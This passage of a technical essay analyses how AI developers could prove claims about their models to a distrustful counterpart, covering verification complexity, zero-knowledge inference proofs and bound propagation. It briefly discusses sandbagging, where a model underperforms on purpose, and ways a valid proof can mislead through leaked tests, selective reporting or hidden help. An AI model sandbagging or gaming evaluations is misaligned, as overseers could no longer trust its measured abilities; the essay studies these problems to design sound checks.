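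Wurm proves that deciding whether some permitted weights and some input meet the condition is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the existential theory of the reals. This class covers questions about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and it lies between NP and PSPACE. The result holds even for networks without any ReLU, for which all the usual verification questions are easy, and even if each weight can change only slightly. It requires that the network can use the same stored weight in two places.

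This matters less for a bargain, because computers store weights in a finite set of values. The changed weights and the input together are therefore an ordinary certificate, which puts the claim "some change works" back in NP and "no change works" back in coNP. But there are vastly more cases than for one fixed network.

| Claim | Form | Example | Difficulty | Short certificate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
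| Point | $\Phi$ on listed inputs | The model solves these 500 tasks | Easy: run it | None needed beyond the weights |
| Existential | $\exists x$ | Some prompt makes it break in | NP-complete | Yes, usually the prompt |
| Universal | $\forall x$ | No prompt makes it break in | coNP-complete | Not in general |
| Average | Mean over $x$ | It solves 80 percent of such tasks | #P-hard to compute exactly | Not in general, but a random sample gives an estimate |
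| Trigger | $\exists t\, \forall x$ | Some phrase always makes it concede | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Not in general |
| Some change of weights | $\exists p\, \exists x$ | A small change would let it break in | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, or NP-complete for stored values | Yes for stored values |
| Every change of weights | $\forall p\, \forall x$ | No small change would let it break in | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete (the mirror image of $\exists\mathbb{R}$), or coNP-complete for stored values | Not in general |

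### Agents that run for many steps

The table assumes that the network runs once. A language model produces a token, adds it to its context and runs again, perhaps millions of times. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a much simpler loop, in which a ReLU network only four units wide takes its own output as its next input. They asked whether some starting point in one region ever leads to another region. The answer depends on the time limit:

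- If the limit is written out with one mark per step, the question is NP-complete.
- If the limit is an ordinary binary number, the question is NEXP-complete. Forty binary digits are enough to allow 1.1 trillion steps, so checking even one run can take exponentially longer than reading the claim.
- If there is no limit, the question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every such network.

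In the proof, the network imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of zeros and ones. The network stores a stretch of tape as a number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. Multiplying by 4 brings the next digit to the front. Most starting points do not encode a valid tape, so the fourth unit sets a permanent flag as soon as the network reads a digit other than 1 or 3.

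This trick needs numbers with unlimited digits. A 16-bit number holds only eight base-4 digits, so a network using 16-bit numbers can't store an endless tape in one. Bournez and colleagues also leave open what happens with trained networks, and their results don't cover attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, show a similar pattern. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) considered transformers that accept or reject texts, and asked whether a given transformer accepts at least one text.

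| Limits on the computation | Is there a text that the transformer accepts? |
| --- | --- |
| No limit on length, and precision that can grow with the text | Undecidable |
| Maximum length, written out mark by mark | NP-complete |
| Maximum length, given as a binary number | NEXP-complete |
| Fixed precision, no limit on length | Decidable, but NEXP-hard |

Fixed precision helps because a transformer with coarse numbers cannot tell all very long texts apart. Sälzer and colleagues show that if such a transformer uses a common way of encoding word positions and accepts any text, it also accepts one of at most exponential length, so a search can stop at that length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) uses a different model of fixed-precision transformers and places the question of whether one accepts any text in an even harder class, EXPSPACE, which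 allows exponential memory. The undecidability proof uses a simplified form of attention that considers only the highest-scoring positions, and it is unclear whether the proof applies to the smoother form that most models use.

A and B can avoid the worst rows by stating limits. If the predicate fixes the context length, precision and number of steps, and these are small enough for the agent to be run, an existential claim about the agent is back in NP. Its certificate is the prompt plus any random numbers the agent used.

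### Rice's theorem and agents with limited memory

Rice's theorem is the basis for a broader argument that this sorting doesn't matter. As *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* states it, the theorem covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, and no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version for recurrent networks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that every non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to agents that interact with an environment. If this argument settled the matter, A could never prove that its agent is harmless.

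The theorem doesn't settle the matter, partly because it is about a single method that must work for all programs. Someone may still be able to prove a property of one particular program, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) warns against reading the theorem as ruling this out. For example, a program that prints "I refuse" and stops will obviously never accept an offer. A only has to prove something about its own agent, and can choose an agent for which that is possible.

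The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with a context window of a given length can compute essentially what an ordinary machine with that much memory can. The transformer is Turing-complete only if its window can grow without limit. *Position* (2026) similarly finds that systems that summarise their old context to make room for new text need only constant memory if their window and precision are fixed.

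A system with $s$ bits of memory has at most $2^s$ states. If it runs without outside input for more than $2^s$ steps, it must repeat a state, and if it always acts the same way in the same state, it then loops forever. In principle, one could answer any question about what it will ever do by exploring all its states. For 40 bits, that means up to 1.1 trillion states. A context window of 100,000 tokens holds about 1.7 million bits, so exploring every state of a real agent is infeasible.

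Still, the change from "undecidable" to "decidable but slow" matters. Answering a question such as "can any starting text ever lead this agent to attack?" requires memory that grows only modestly with the agent's own memory, even if the search takes astronomically long. The question is therefore in PSPACE, where other kinds of proof are available.

The argument covers the whole agent only if all of it is bounded. An agent that can write files or rent more machines has memory outside its context window, so A would have to include a limit on storage or running time in the set-up, and B would need a reason to believe the limit will hold.

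### Hard in the worst case

"coNP-complete" describes the hardest networks of each size, but A needs to prove something about only one network. The count of 1.1 trillion runs also assumes the crudest method. Programs that solve logic puzzles can rule out huge numbers of assignments at once, and Czerner and colleagues work with proofs that such programs produced for formulas with up to 250 variables. Trying every assignment of 250 variables would take about $10^{75}$ attempts. Practical verifiers for neural networks use similar shortcuts.

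Under a standard assumption, a network can be hard to verify even if its weights aren't exactly right. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under that assumption, that when a little random noise is added to every weight, no verifier that is always right can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or far from it, with at least a tenth of the clauses false under every assignment. The gap between the two cases grows with the size of the formula, so small noise in each weight almost never closes it.

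So the hard cases are less fragile than one might hope. But in this result an opponent picks the starting network, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Whether they are hard remains the important open question, and it isn't settled by worst-case theorems or by successes on small networks.

A also has an advantage that a general-purpose verifier lacks, because it may know why its network behaves as it does. Bollig gives a second network with the same layout as the one above but simpler weights:

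$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

This one does return the larger of its two inputs. Two lines of algebra prove that the output is at least $x_1$ for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. The last two terms always add to $x_2$, and the first is at least $x_1 - x_2$, so the total is at least $x_1$.

A company that expects to bargain could build its network so that such an argument exists, for instance by making the lowest offer the network accepts rise steadily with some input. An ordinary trained network may have no such argument, so if A offers no proof of harmlessness, B cannot tell whether the claim is false or A has just not found one.

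### Replacing the certificate with questions

Even without a short certificate, A may be able to convince B by answering questions. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) describes an ordinary certificate as the special case of an interactive proof in which the prover sends one message and the verifier is then certain. If the verifier may ask random questions, as with the locked boxes, the prover can prove much more. Every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a fast verifier, by a 1992 theorem known as IP = PSPACE. These questions include universal, average and trigger claims, and claims that range over weights.

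A small example shows how B can check a sum over all assignments without computing it. A claims that nothing satisfies the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y". Both sides turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false:

$$f(x,y) = (x + y - xy)(1-x)(1-y)$$

A's claim now says that $f$ adds up to 0 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1.

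1. A adds up $f$ over both values of y, leaves x open and sends the result, $g(x) = x(1-x)$. B checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 0$.
2. B picks a random number, say 5, and computes $g(5) = -20$. A must now show that $f(5,y)$ adds up to −20 over both values of y.
3. A sends $h(y) = -4(5-4y)(1-y)$, which should equal $f(5,y)$. B checks that $h(0) + h(1) = -20$.
4. B picks another random number, say 3, and works out $h(3)$ and $f(5,3)$. Both are −56, so B accepts.

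If some assignment satisfied the formula, the true sum would not be 0, and A would have to send a false polynomial in step 1. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so after B picks a random number, A almost always has another false statement to defend. This continues until B computes the last value itself and catches the lie. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which gives B a huge range of numbers to choose from.

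With 40 variables, B needs 40 such rounds and one evaluation of $f$. The interaction saves B time, but A must still add up trillions of values if it follows the recipe directly. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023) that exponential work for the prover is unavoidable in general unless P, the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly, equals PSPACE.

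B also can't do the last evaluation alone if $f$ comes from A's secret weights. A could instead commit to each answer and then prove in zero knowledge that the answers pass all of B's checks and fit the committed weights. Couillard and colleagues note that every problem in PSPACE has a zero-knowledge proof, so their protocol can in principle have one too, but they leave open whether it would be practical.

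Newer protocols try to make the prover's work depend on how hard the particular case is. Couillard and colleagues start from a standard algorithm that solves logical problems with compact diagrams. Answering the verifier's questions adds only work proportional to what the algorithm has already done, and in their experiments the chance of error was at most one in ten billion. If A can establish the fact for itself by this method, it can also convince B with a similar amount of work.

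Czerner and colleagues do something similar for refutations, which are step-by-step derivations of a contradiction from a formula. A refutation can be exponentially larger than its formula, and Couillard and colleagues mention some that run to petabytes. With the protocol, B doesn't have to read the refutation. The provers took about 150 times as long as a solver took to find a refutation, but the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker.

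That protocol needs two provers that cannot communicate, or one that can be trusted to answer certain questions without remembering earlier ones. B can't check either condition remotely, and Czerner and colleagues say that such protocols are unsuitable where security is needed. Against an opponent with a reason to cheat, B would have to physically isolate the two machines or use a single-prover protocol. The 2024 protocol needs only one prover, but it works with an older kind of refutation that is usually much larger. The scale is also far from that of a language model. The largest formulas in the 2026 tests had 250 variables, which is about how many it would take to encode fifteen tokens of a prompt, before adding any for the network.

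## Proving that a model can do something

A bargainer that wants to look strong can avoid the hardest kinds of claim. To support a capability lower bound, A can use a point claim or an existential claim, both of which mostly require just running the model. Choosing the tasks is difficult because A would prefer easy ones, and success on those gives B no reason to think A is strong.

### Commit first, then draw the tasks

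The standard answer is to fix the model before anyone knows the tasks:

1. A and B agree on a source of tasks, a scoring rule and a set-up.
2. A sends B its weight commitment.
3. B or a public random source draws the tasks.
4. A runs the committed model on them.
5. A scores the answers by the agreed rule.
6. A proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights, with the agreed set-up, gave answers that earn this score. B checks the proof.

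In the version by Liang and colleagues, the model's owner must also fix the circuit (the exact list of arithmetic steps that the proof will cover) before the draw. Otherwise the owner could keep the same weights but adapt the calculation to the tasks. The auditor can choose almost any score a computer can calculate, such as the model's error in predicting a text or its accuracy on labelled questions.

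Ideally both sides select the tasks together, because A alone would pick easy ones and B alone might pick unfairly hard ones. Each side can commit to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the tasks. Neither can control the sum, because each fixed its number without knowing the other's. A could still refuse to reveal its number if it saw that the sum would be unfavourable, so B should count a refusal as a failed test.

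A doesn't have to finish the proof on the day of the test. South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the model's owner gives the answers immediately and the proof later. In a bargain, A could commit to its answers within an hour of the draw and then spend days on the proof. The deadline is useful because the proof itself contains no information about timing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes a similar point about a system for checking commercial AI services, where the proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation but not which machine did the work.

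### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

South and colleagues gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for many types of model. Their software turns a model into a circuit, makes a separate proof for each input and bundles the proofs into one certificate of the score. They reported these times for a single proof:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
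| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| LSTM (an older kind of text network) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

The language model took about twenty times as long as the image generator, although it has only a quarter as many weights, because proving time depends on the number of arithmetic operations. Each proof covers one token. A would need 32 days to prove 1,000 one-token answers one after another, and this model is far too small to be useful in a conflict.

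The simplest kind of bundle shows B every answer, which B could use to train a copy of the model. South and colleagues describe an extra proof that reveals only the score. This proof is fairly easy to produce for multiple-choice questions but much harder for programming tasks, because it must also cover running the code the model wrote.

Progress since then has been fast. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Solberg reports their time in *Sable* (2026) as about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given reply.

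The FlashProve team tested the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prototype handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. At that speed, A could prove one-token answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours.

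The proofs still take roughly 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), published two months before FlashProve, judged such overheads far too high for commercial use. But a bargainer needs perhaps a thousand proofs, once, so it can tolerate the overhead more easily than a company that serves millions of customers.

Existing systems prove short answers more completely than long ones. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. Solberg notes that an optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than "the model's top choice". Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies exactly, and took 92.5 seconds for a sequence of 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights. But Sable is not zero knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights. A could use FlashProve today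 for a multiple-choice test, but to prove a long piece of work it would have to accept the looser standard or give up zero knowledge.

FlashProve and Sable also prove the output of a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change slightly with the order of operations, so there is no single correct output to prove. The copy's output can differ from the original's. Solberg's copy of the 32-billion-weight model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. The copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

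Song objects that the whole-number copy isn't the model that customers use. This seems a serious problem for customers but a mild one for B, because if the copy solved 900 tasks, A has a model that can solve them and can use it in the conflict.

Song's alternative is to leave the floating-point model as it is and check random parts of its computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model, but it doesn't prove ability, because a human expert could supply the tokens that matter. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the tokens makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and even then a single token can decide a multiple-choice question.

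### What 900 out of 1,000 tells B

Suppose A's model passes 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks. B cares less about these particular tasks than about how often the model would pass new ones. Call that true rate $p$ and the measured rate $\hat p$. For $n$ independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured rate is too high by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

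To get 99 percent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for $t$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.048$$

B can therefore conclude with 99 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 0.900 − 0.048 = 0.852. More precisely, if the true rate were below 0.852, the model would have at most a 1 percent chance of scoring 900 or better. Hoeffding's inequality gives a somewhat low bound because it holds for any score between 0 and 1. An exact calculation for pass-or-fail tasks gives about 0.876.

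| Tasks drawn | Measured rate | True rate is at least (99 percent confidence, Hoeffding) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.748 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.885 |

The score of 900 is proved, but the rate of 0.852 is inferred from it. Liang and colleagues put the security of their protocol at about 127 bits, which roughly means a cheat would need $2^{127}$ steps of computation to get a false score accepted. The inference from score to rate fails one time in a hundred, however good the cryptography is. If B wants the chance of error to be one in a million, the same 900 passes support a rate of only 0.817. The inference also covers only new tasks drawn in the same way from the same source.

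This is often sufficient for bargaining. In the earlier example, a proof prevented the fight only if a weak A had less than about a 21 percent chance of passing the test. Suppose that a strong A solves 90 percent of the tasks in the long run, a weak A solves 80 percent, and the pass mark is 85 percent. With 1,000 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality puts both the weak A's chance of passing and the strong A's chance of failing below 0.7 percent. Random variation is then no longer a reason to fight. It is still uncertain whether agents that score 90 percent win more fights than agents that score 80 percent.

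### Proving a single success

Sometimes A needs to show only one success. If A claims that it can break into a certain kind of system, a single break-in may be enough, however many attempts it took.

The best-known example from cryptography concerns software flaws. A takes a program $P$ that both sides have and a rule that $P$ should never break, such as "never read memory outside the assigned area". The claim is existential:

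$$\exists x : \; P \text{ breaks the rule when it runs on input } x$$

The input $x$ is the certificate. A runs $P$ on $x$ and proves in zero knowledge that every step was executed correctly and that one of them broke the rule. B learns that the flaw exists and that A knows an input that triggers it, but not what the input is. In 2023 Cuéllar and colleagues presented Cheesecloth, a tool that made such proofs for real programs. Their examples included already public flaws in older versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and FFmpeg, a widely used video program.

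Such a proof shows that A knows a flaw, but not that A's model can find flaws, since A may have bought the information or hired a human expert. To connect the flaw to the model, A must commit to the weights, let B choose the program $P$, and then give a single proof that the committed model produced $x$ when given $P$ and that $x$ breaks the rule. If the model worked as an agent with tools, the proof must cover every step it took. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of this sort for a real run of a coding assistant. The proof took 99.74 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check.

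A single success is also very weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. If A tried a thousand times and proves only the run that worked, the true success rate may be a tenth of a percent. That is far too low if the first failure would alert the opponent.

A would also lose part of its strength by proving a flaw in B's own software, much as Japan would have by explaining its war plan in 1904. A zero-knowledge proof hides the input, but B still learns that the flaw exists and can search for it and repair it. A test on comparable software that B does not use would avoid this, though B would find it less convincing.

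### Why passing is harder to fake than failing

A model that can solve a task can always give a wrong answer on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but a model that can't solve it can only guess at the right answer. On a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 250 right, and by Hoeffding's inequality its chance of reaching 900 is less than one in $10^{366}$.

A verified score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, whatever the motives of the model or its owner. A better set-up might raise the score, but B doesn't have to worry much about this, because an A that wants to look strong will look for the best set-up on its own.

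Capability lower bounds are therefore the most promising kind of claim for a bargainer to prove. But the argument holds only if the right answers came from the model's own ability and B sees a fair sample of them. A can violate either condition without stating anything false in the proof.

### How a valid proof can still mislead

A may know the tasks in advance. Committing before the draw does not help if the tasks come from a public list of 10,000 questions, because A can train its model on the whole list and commit afterwards. Models are often trained on test questions without any intent to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models, and that such leaks raise scores more in larger models. A program that can generate a practically unlimited number of tasks solves part of the problem.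 If A trains on tasks of that type, the model has learned to solve them, but the skill may not extend to anything else.

B could instead write secret questions. But A has to see them to run the model, so B can use each question only once. Trask and colleagues avoid this with a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts whatever it is working on and signs a record of the software it runs. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed before. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google did not see the prompts. The estimated computing overhead is below 5 percent, far less than FlashProve's.

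Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the enclave requires both sides to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider won't work together against them. In this trial, Google supplied the model and the cloud, its services signed and verified the record of the software, and some of its code was not open to inspection. The evaluators accepted these conditions, but two bargainers close to conflict probably wouldn't unless they could find hardware that neither of them controls.

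Another way to mislead is to take many tests and show only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. A may use whichever model it likes, but the top scorer was probably also lucky. If each test has a 1 percent chance of overstating the true rate by more than the margin, the chance that at least one of 27 independent tests does so is about 24 percent.

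B can correct for this if it knows the number of tests. With $k$ tests, it replaces the allowed error of 0.01 by $0.01/k$, which changes the margin to

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(100k)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 tasks per test, the guaranteed rate falls from 0.852 for one test to 0.837 for 27, and would fall only to 0.804 for a million. Shorter tests have much larger margins. With 50 tasks per test, the margin is 0.21 for one test and 0.43 for a million.

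A large $k$ is a realistic worry if A selects the tasks by a fixed rule from its own commitment, a common way to avoid a live exchange with B. A can then keep committing to the same weights, using a new random number each time, until a commitment yields easy tasks. Song's security calculations allow for a provider that keeps restarting in this way. The simplest defence is for B to receive the commitment before the tasks are drawn and to count every draw, including those A abandons.

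A can do the same thing within a test by running the model ten times on each task and proving only the best run. The agreed set-up prevents this if it fixes the number of attempts and the model's random numbers. Solberg's system derives the random numbers from a number the customer supplies. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check this part of the process.

Outside help is harder to exclude. A proof that the committed weights produced an answer from a given prompt doesn't show that the model can do the task if the prompt contained the answer. For a simple test, B can prevent this by insisting on fixed, public instructions with nothing added except the task. But an agent with tools needs information from outside, and an apparent search engine may be a stronger model or a group of human experts. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' output from what the proof covers.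 A could limit the agent to tools that run inside the proof, such as a calculator or a fixed collection of documents, but the test would then be less like the real contest.

If the experts who help A pass the test could also help it in a conflict, they are part of its strength and B should take them into account. Their help misleads B only if A wouldn't have it in a conflict, for example because the experts need a week for each answer. Requiring A to commit to its answers by a deadline removes most of the advantage it gets from such help.

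B may learn little about a real contest from even an honest test, which is another instance of the specification gap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured different abilities and could not substitute for one another. Versions shortened by 97 to 99 percent could still reproduce the full results, but this does not show that the full benchmarks predict how a model behaves in use. The study concerns safety rather than strength, but there is no obvious reason tests of strength would need less checking.

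Small differences in a test score can also become large ones in a contest. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each as hard as one test task, and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps completes the attack 3.4 percent of the time. At 85.2 percent, the rate B can be confident of, that falls to 0.6 percent. A real agent can often recover from a failed step, which would raise both figures, but a real opponent would respond to the attack, which would lower them. To know which effect is larger, B would need results from long tasks with an active defender, which are currently the hardest tasks to make proofs for.

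## Proving a claim about every input in a set

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody runs. To prove that its model never does a certain thing, A must also cover the inputs that nobody has run, which requires reasoning from the weights. A network only multiplies, adds and applies simple non-linear steps, so A can pass a whole range of inputs through the arithmetic at once and get bounds on the outputs. This method is called bound propagation.

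### Bounds for a network with two inputs

Take a network with two ReLU units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both inputs can be any number from 0 to 1. The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

1. $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves these values unchanged.
2. $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns this range into 0 to 1.
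3. The output is the first term minus the second, so it lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These few additions prove that the output is at most 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs. But the true range is 0 to 2, so the method fails to prove that the output is never negative. Step 3 pairs the smallest first term with the largest second term, and no input produces both, because the first term is 0 only if both inputs are 0 and the second is 1 only if $x_1$ is 1.

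Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace this looseness to the fact that intervals treat each value as independent of the others. The CROWN algorithm does better because it expresses its bounds as linear functions of the original inputs. If the input $a$ of a ReLU unit can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, CROWN encloses the unit between two straight lines:

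$$\lambda a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(a-l)$$

The slope $\lambda$ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the second unit's input ranges from −1 to 1, so its upper line is $(a+1)/2$. The first unit never receives a negative input, so it equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly. Since the network subtracts the second unit, the upper line for that unit gives a lower bound for the output:

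$$f \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 1) \;=\; \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac32 x_2 - \tfrac12$$

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. This lower bound is better than −1 but still doesn't prove that the output is never negative.

Splitting the problem into two cases closes the gap. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the second unit is on and the output is $2x_2$. Otherwise that unit is off and the output is $x_1 + x_2$. The output cannot be negative in either case.

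| Method | Range it proves |
| --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 2 |
| CROWN | −0.5 to 2 |
| CROWN with one split | 0 to 2 (exact) |

In a deeper network, CROWN bounds the layers in order. For each one, it writes the layer's values in terms of the previous layer, replaces each ReLU there with whichever of its two lines keeps the bound valid, and repeats this back to the original inputs. It then substitutes the worst inputs from the allowed range. The bounds for one layer determine where to draw the lines for the next.

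Without splitting, CROWN is fast and never proves anything false, but it often returns "unknown". With enough splitting, it always reaches an answer, though each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. We should expect such a trade-off because deciding universal claims is coNP-complete.

### The same bounds in zero knowledge

PANDA, the system of Zhong and colleagues, proves CROWN's bounds without revealing the weights. A and B first agree on the network's layout, an input $x_0$, a distance $\varepsilon$ and the bound to prove. The claim has this form:

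$$\text{for every } x \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_0 \text{ in each coordinate:} \quad C f(x) \le u$$

$C$ is a public table of numbers that combines the network's outputs. For a network that classifies images of digits, the combination might be "score for class 7 minus score for class 3", with $u = 0$. The claim then means that no small change to a given picture of a 3 makes the network score 7 above 3.

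| Stage | What A does |
| --- | --- |
| Outside the proof | Runs CROWN in whole-number arithmetic and keeps a record of every line, intermediate table and bound |
| Commitment | Commits to the weights and to everything in that record |
| Inside the proof | Shows that each substitution is correct, each line lies on the right side of its curve, each rounding follows the rules, and the final bound is no larger than $u$ |

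To check the lines for a ReLU unit, it is enough to confirm that the upper line meets the curve at both ends of the range, as $(a+1)/2$ does at −1 and 1, and that the lower line passes through zero with a permitted slope. Smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh need checks at four points, because the gap between a line and the curve is smallest either at one of the two ends of the range or where the line and curve have the same slope, which happens at no more than two points. Whether the equal-slope points fall inside the range depends on the secret weights, so Zhong and colleagues use a condition that works in either case without revealing which applies.

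The largest networks tested with PANDA have 2.9 million weights and recognise handwritten digits. On one processor core, a proof took 226 seconds for the ReLU version and 334 for the tanh version, and checking it took about 10 and 14 seconds. CROWN alone needs less than half a second, so privacy makes the work hundreds of times slower. PANDA is still much faster than FairProof, an earlier system that lists the possible on-off patterns of the units. On a digit network with only 20 units per hidden layer, PANDA needed 23 seconds, while FairProof spent 32 minutes on preparation alone. Four of FairProof's five proofs then ran for over an hour without finishing, and the fifth ran out of memory.

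The prototype isn't ready for a distrustful opponent. Zhong and colleagues timed a version without the zero-knowledge layer, which they expect to add only a small constant factor. They also haven't shown that rounding can never cause a false bound to be accepted. In their tests on the digit networks, rounding moved the final bounds by at most about 6 percent, but A might look for a case where it has a larger effect. They mention a system called Azkaban that handles rounding rigorously, but its proofs are slower and larger.

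PANDA also inherits CROWN's tendency to end with "unknown". CROWN could prove 54 of 100 claims about a small network that sorts medical questions by risk, but only 3 for a similar network that detects people asking whether they are talking to a robot.

### From one neighbourhood to the whole input space

Each of these proofs covers a small neighbourhood of one chosen input. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues stress that such a proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside that neighbourhood (*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, 2024). Covering every possible image with neighbourhoods is impractical. A digit image has 784 pixels, so if each neighbourhood spans a tenth of each pixel's range, filling the space takes $10^{784}$ neighbourhoods.

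In nearly every useful network, a small change to some inputs changes the answer. This is because a network that gives two different answers has a border between them, and inputs on opposite sides of that border can be arbitrarily close together. To prove a claim about all inputs at once, Athavale and colleagues therefore require the answer to stay the same under small changes only where the network is confident. Their method joins two copies of the network, one for each input in a pair, and checks all pairs together. They tested it on four networks.

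Claims about a whole input space are much easier to prove when the network takes only a few inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that try to prove or refute claims about networks. One set of claims covers large regions of possible flight situations for 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network has about 13,000 weights and takes five measurements. When researchers first studied these claims, some took days to check and some checks never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per claim, proving 139 and refuting 47. Another set contains 12 claims that a controller with two to six inputs meets a safety condition everywhere in a bounded space. Three programs settled all 12.

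In bargaining, A can choose to give an important decision to a small network with a few numerical inputs. It is already practical to prove that a claim about such a network holds for every input in a set, at least when nothing has to be kept secret.

### The largest networks in 2026

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The claims about it cover changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. Its inclusion shows that contestants could attempt networks of this size, but not that they could prove much about them. Another set of claims concerns two much smaller transformers that classify images, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights. The team that supplied them reduced the number of layers and simplified the design to make verification feasible, and the two models classify only about 60 percent of images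 correctly.

Memory is one limit on the size of network a verifier can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with over a billion weights, nearly all in one layer, and it used about 27 gigabytes on a single graphics processor. They measured only memory use and did not check whether the bounds were tight enough to be useful. When a verifier also splits cases, the weights take up only a small share of the memory. For one digit network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes of the lines for all the open cases took about 1.5 gigabytes.

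A can make verification easier by training for it, but this seems to reduce ability. The competition includes image networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to have provable bounds. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of a pixel's range, gets 84 percent of test images right, and the winning program, α,β-CROWN, could prove robustness for 66 percent. The same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, gets 57 percent right, and the provable share falls to 35 percent. Even with 1,000 seconds for each claim, α,β-CROWN left about 5 percent of the claims about these networks unsettled.

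B also has reason not to trust a verification program's output on its own. In the competition, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs of true claims as a long-term goal for the competition. PANDA already provides this kind of proof. It checks the bounds themselves, so a bug in the search for them does not make the proof unsound.

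### Average claims and compact proofs

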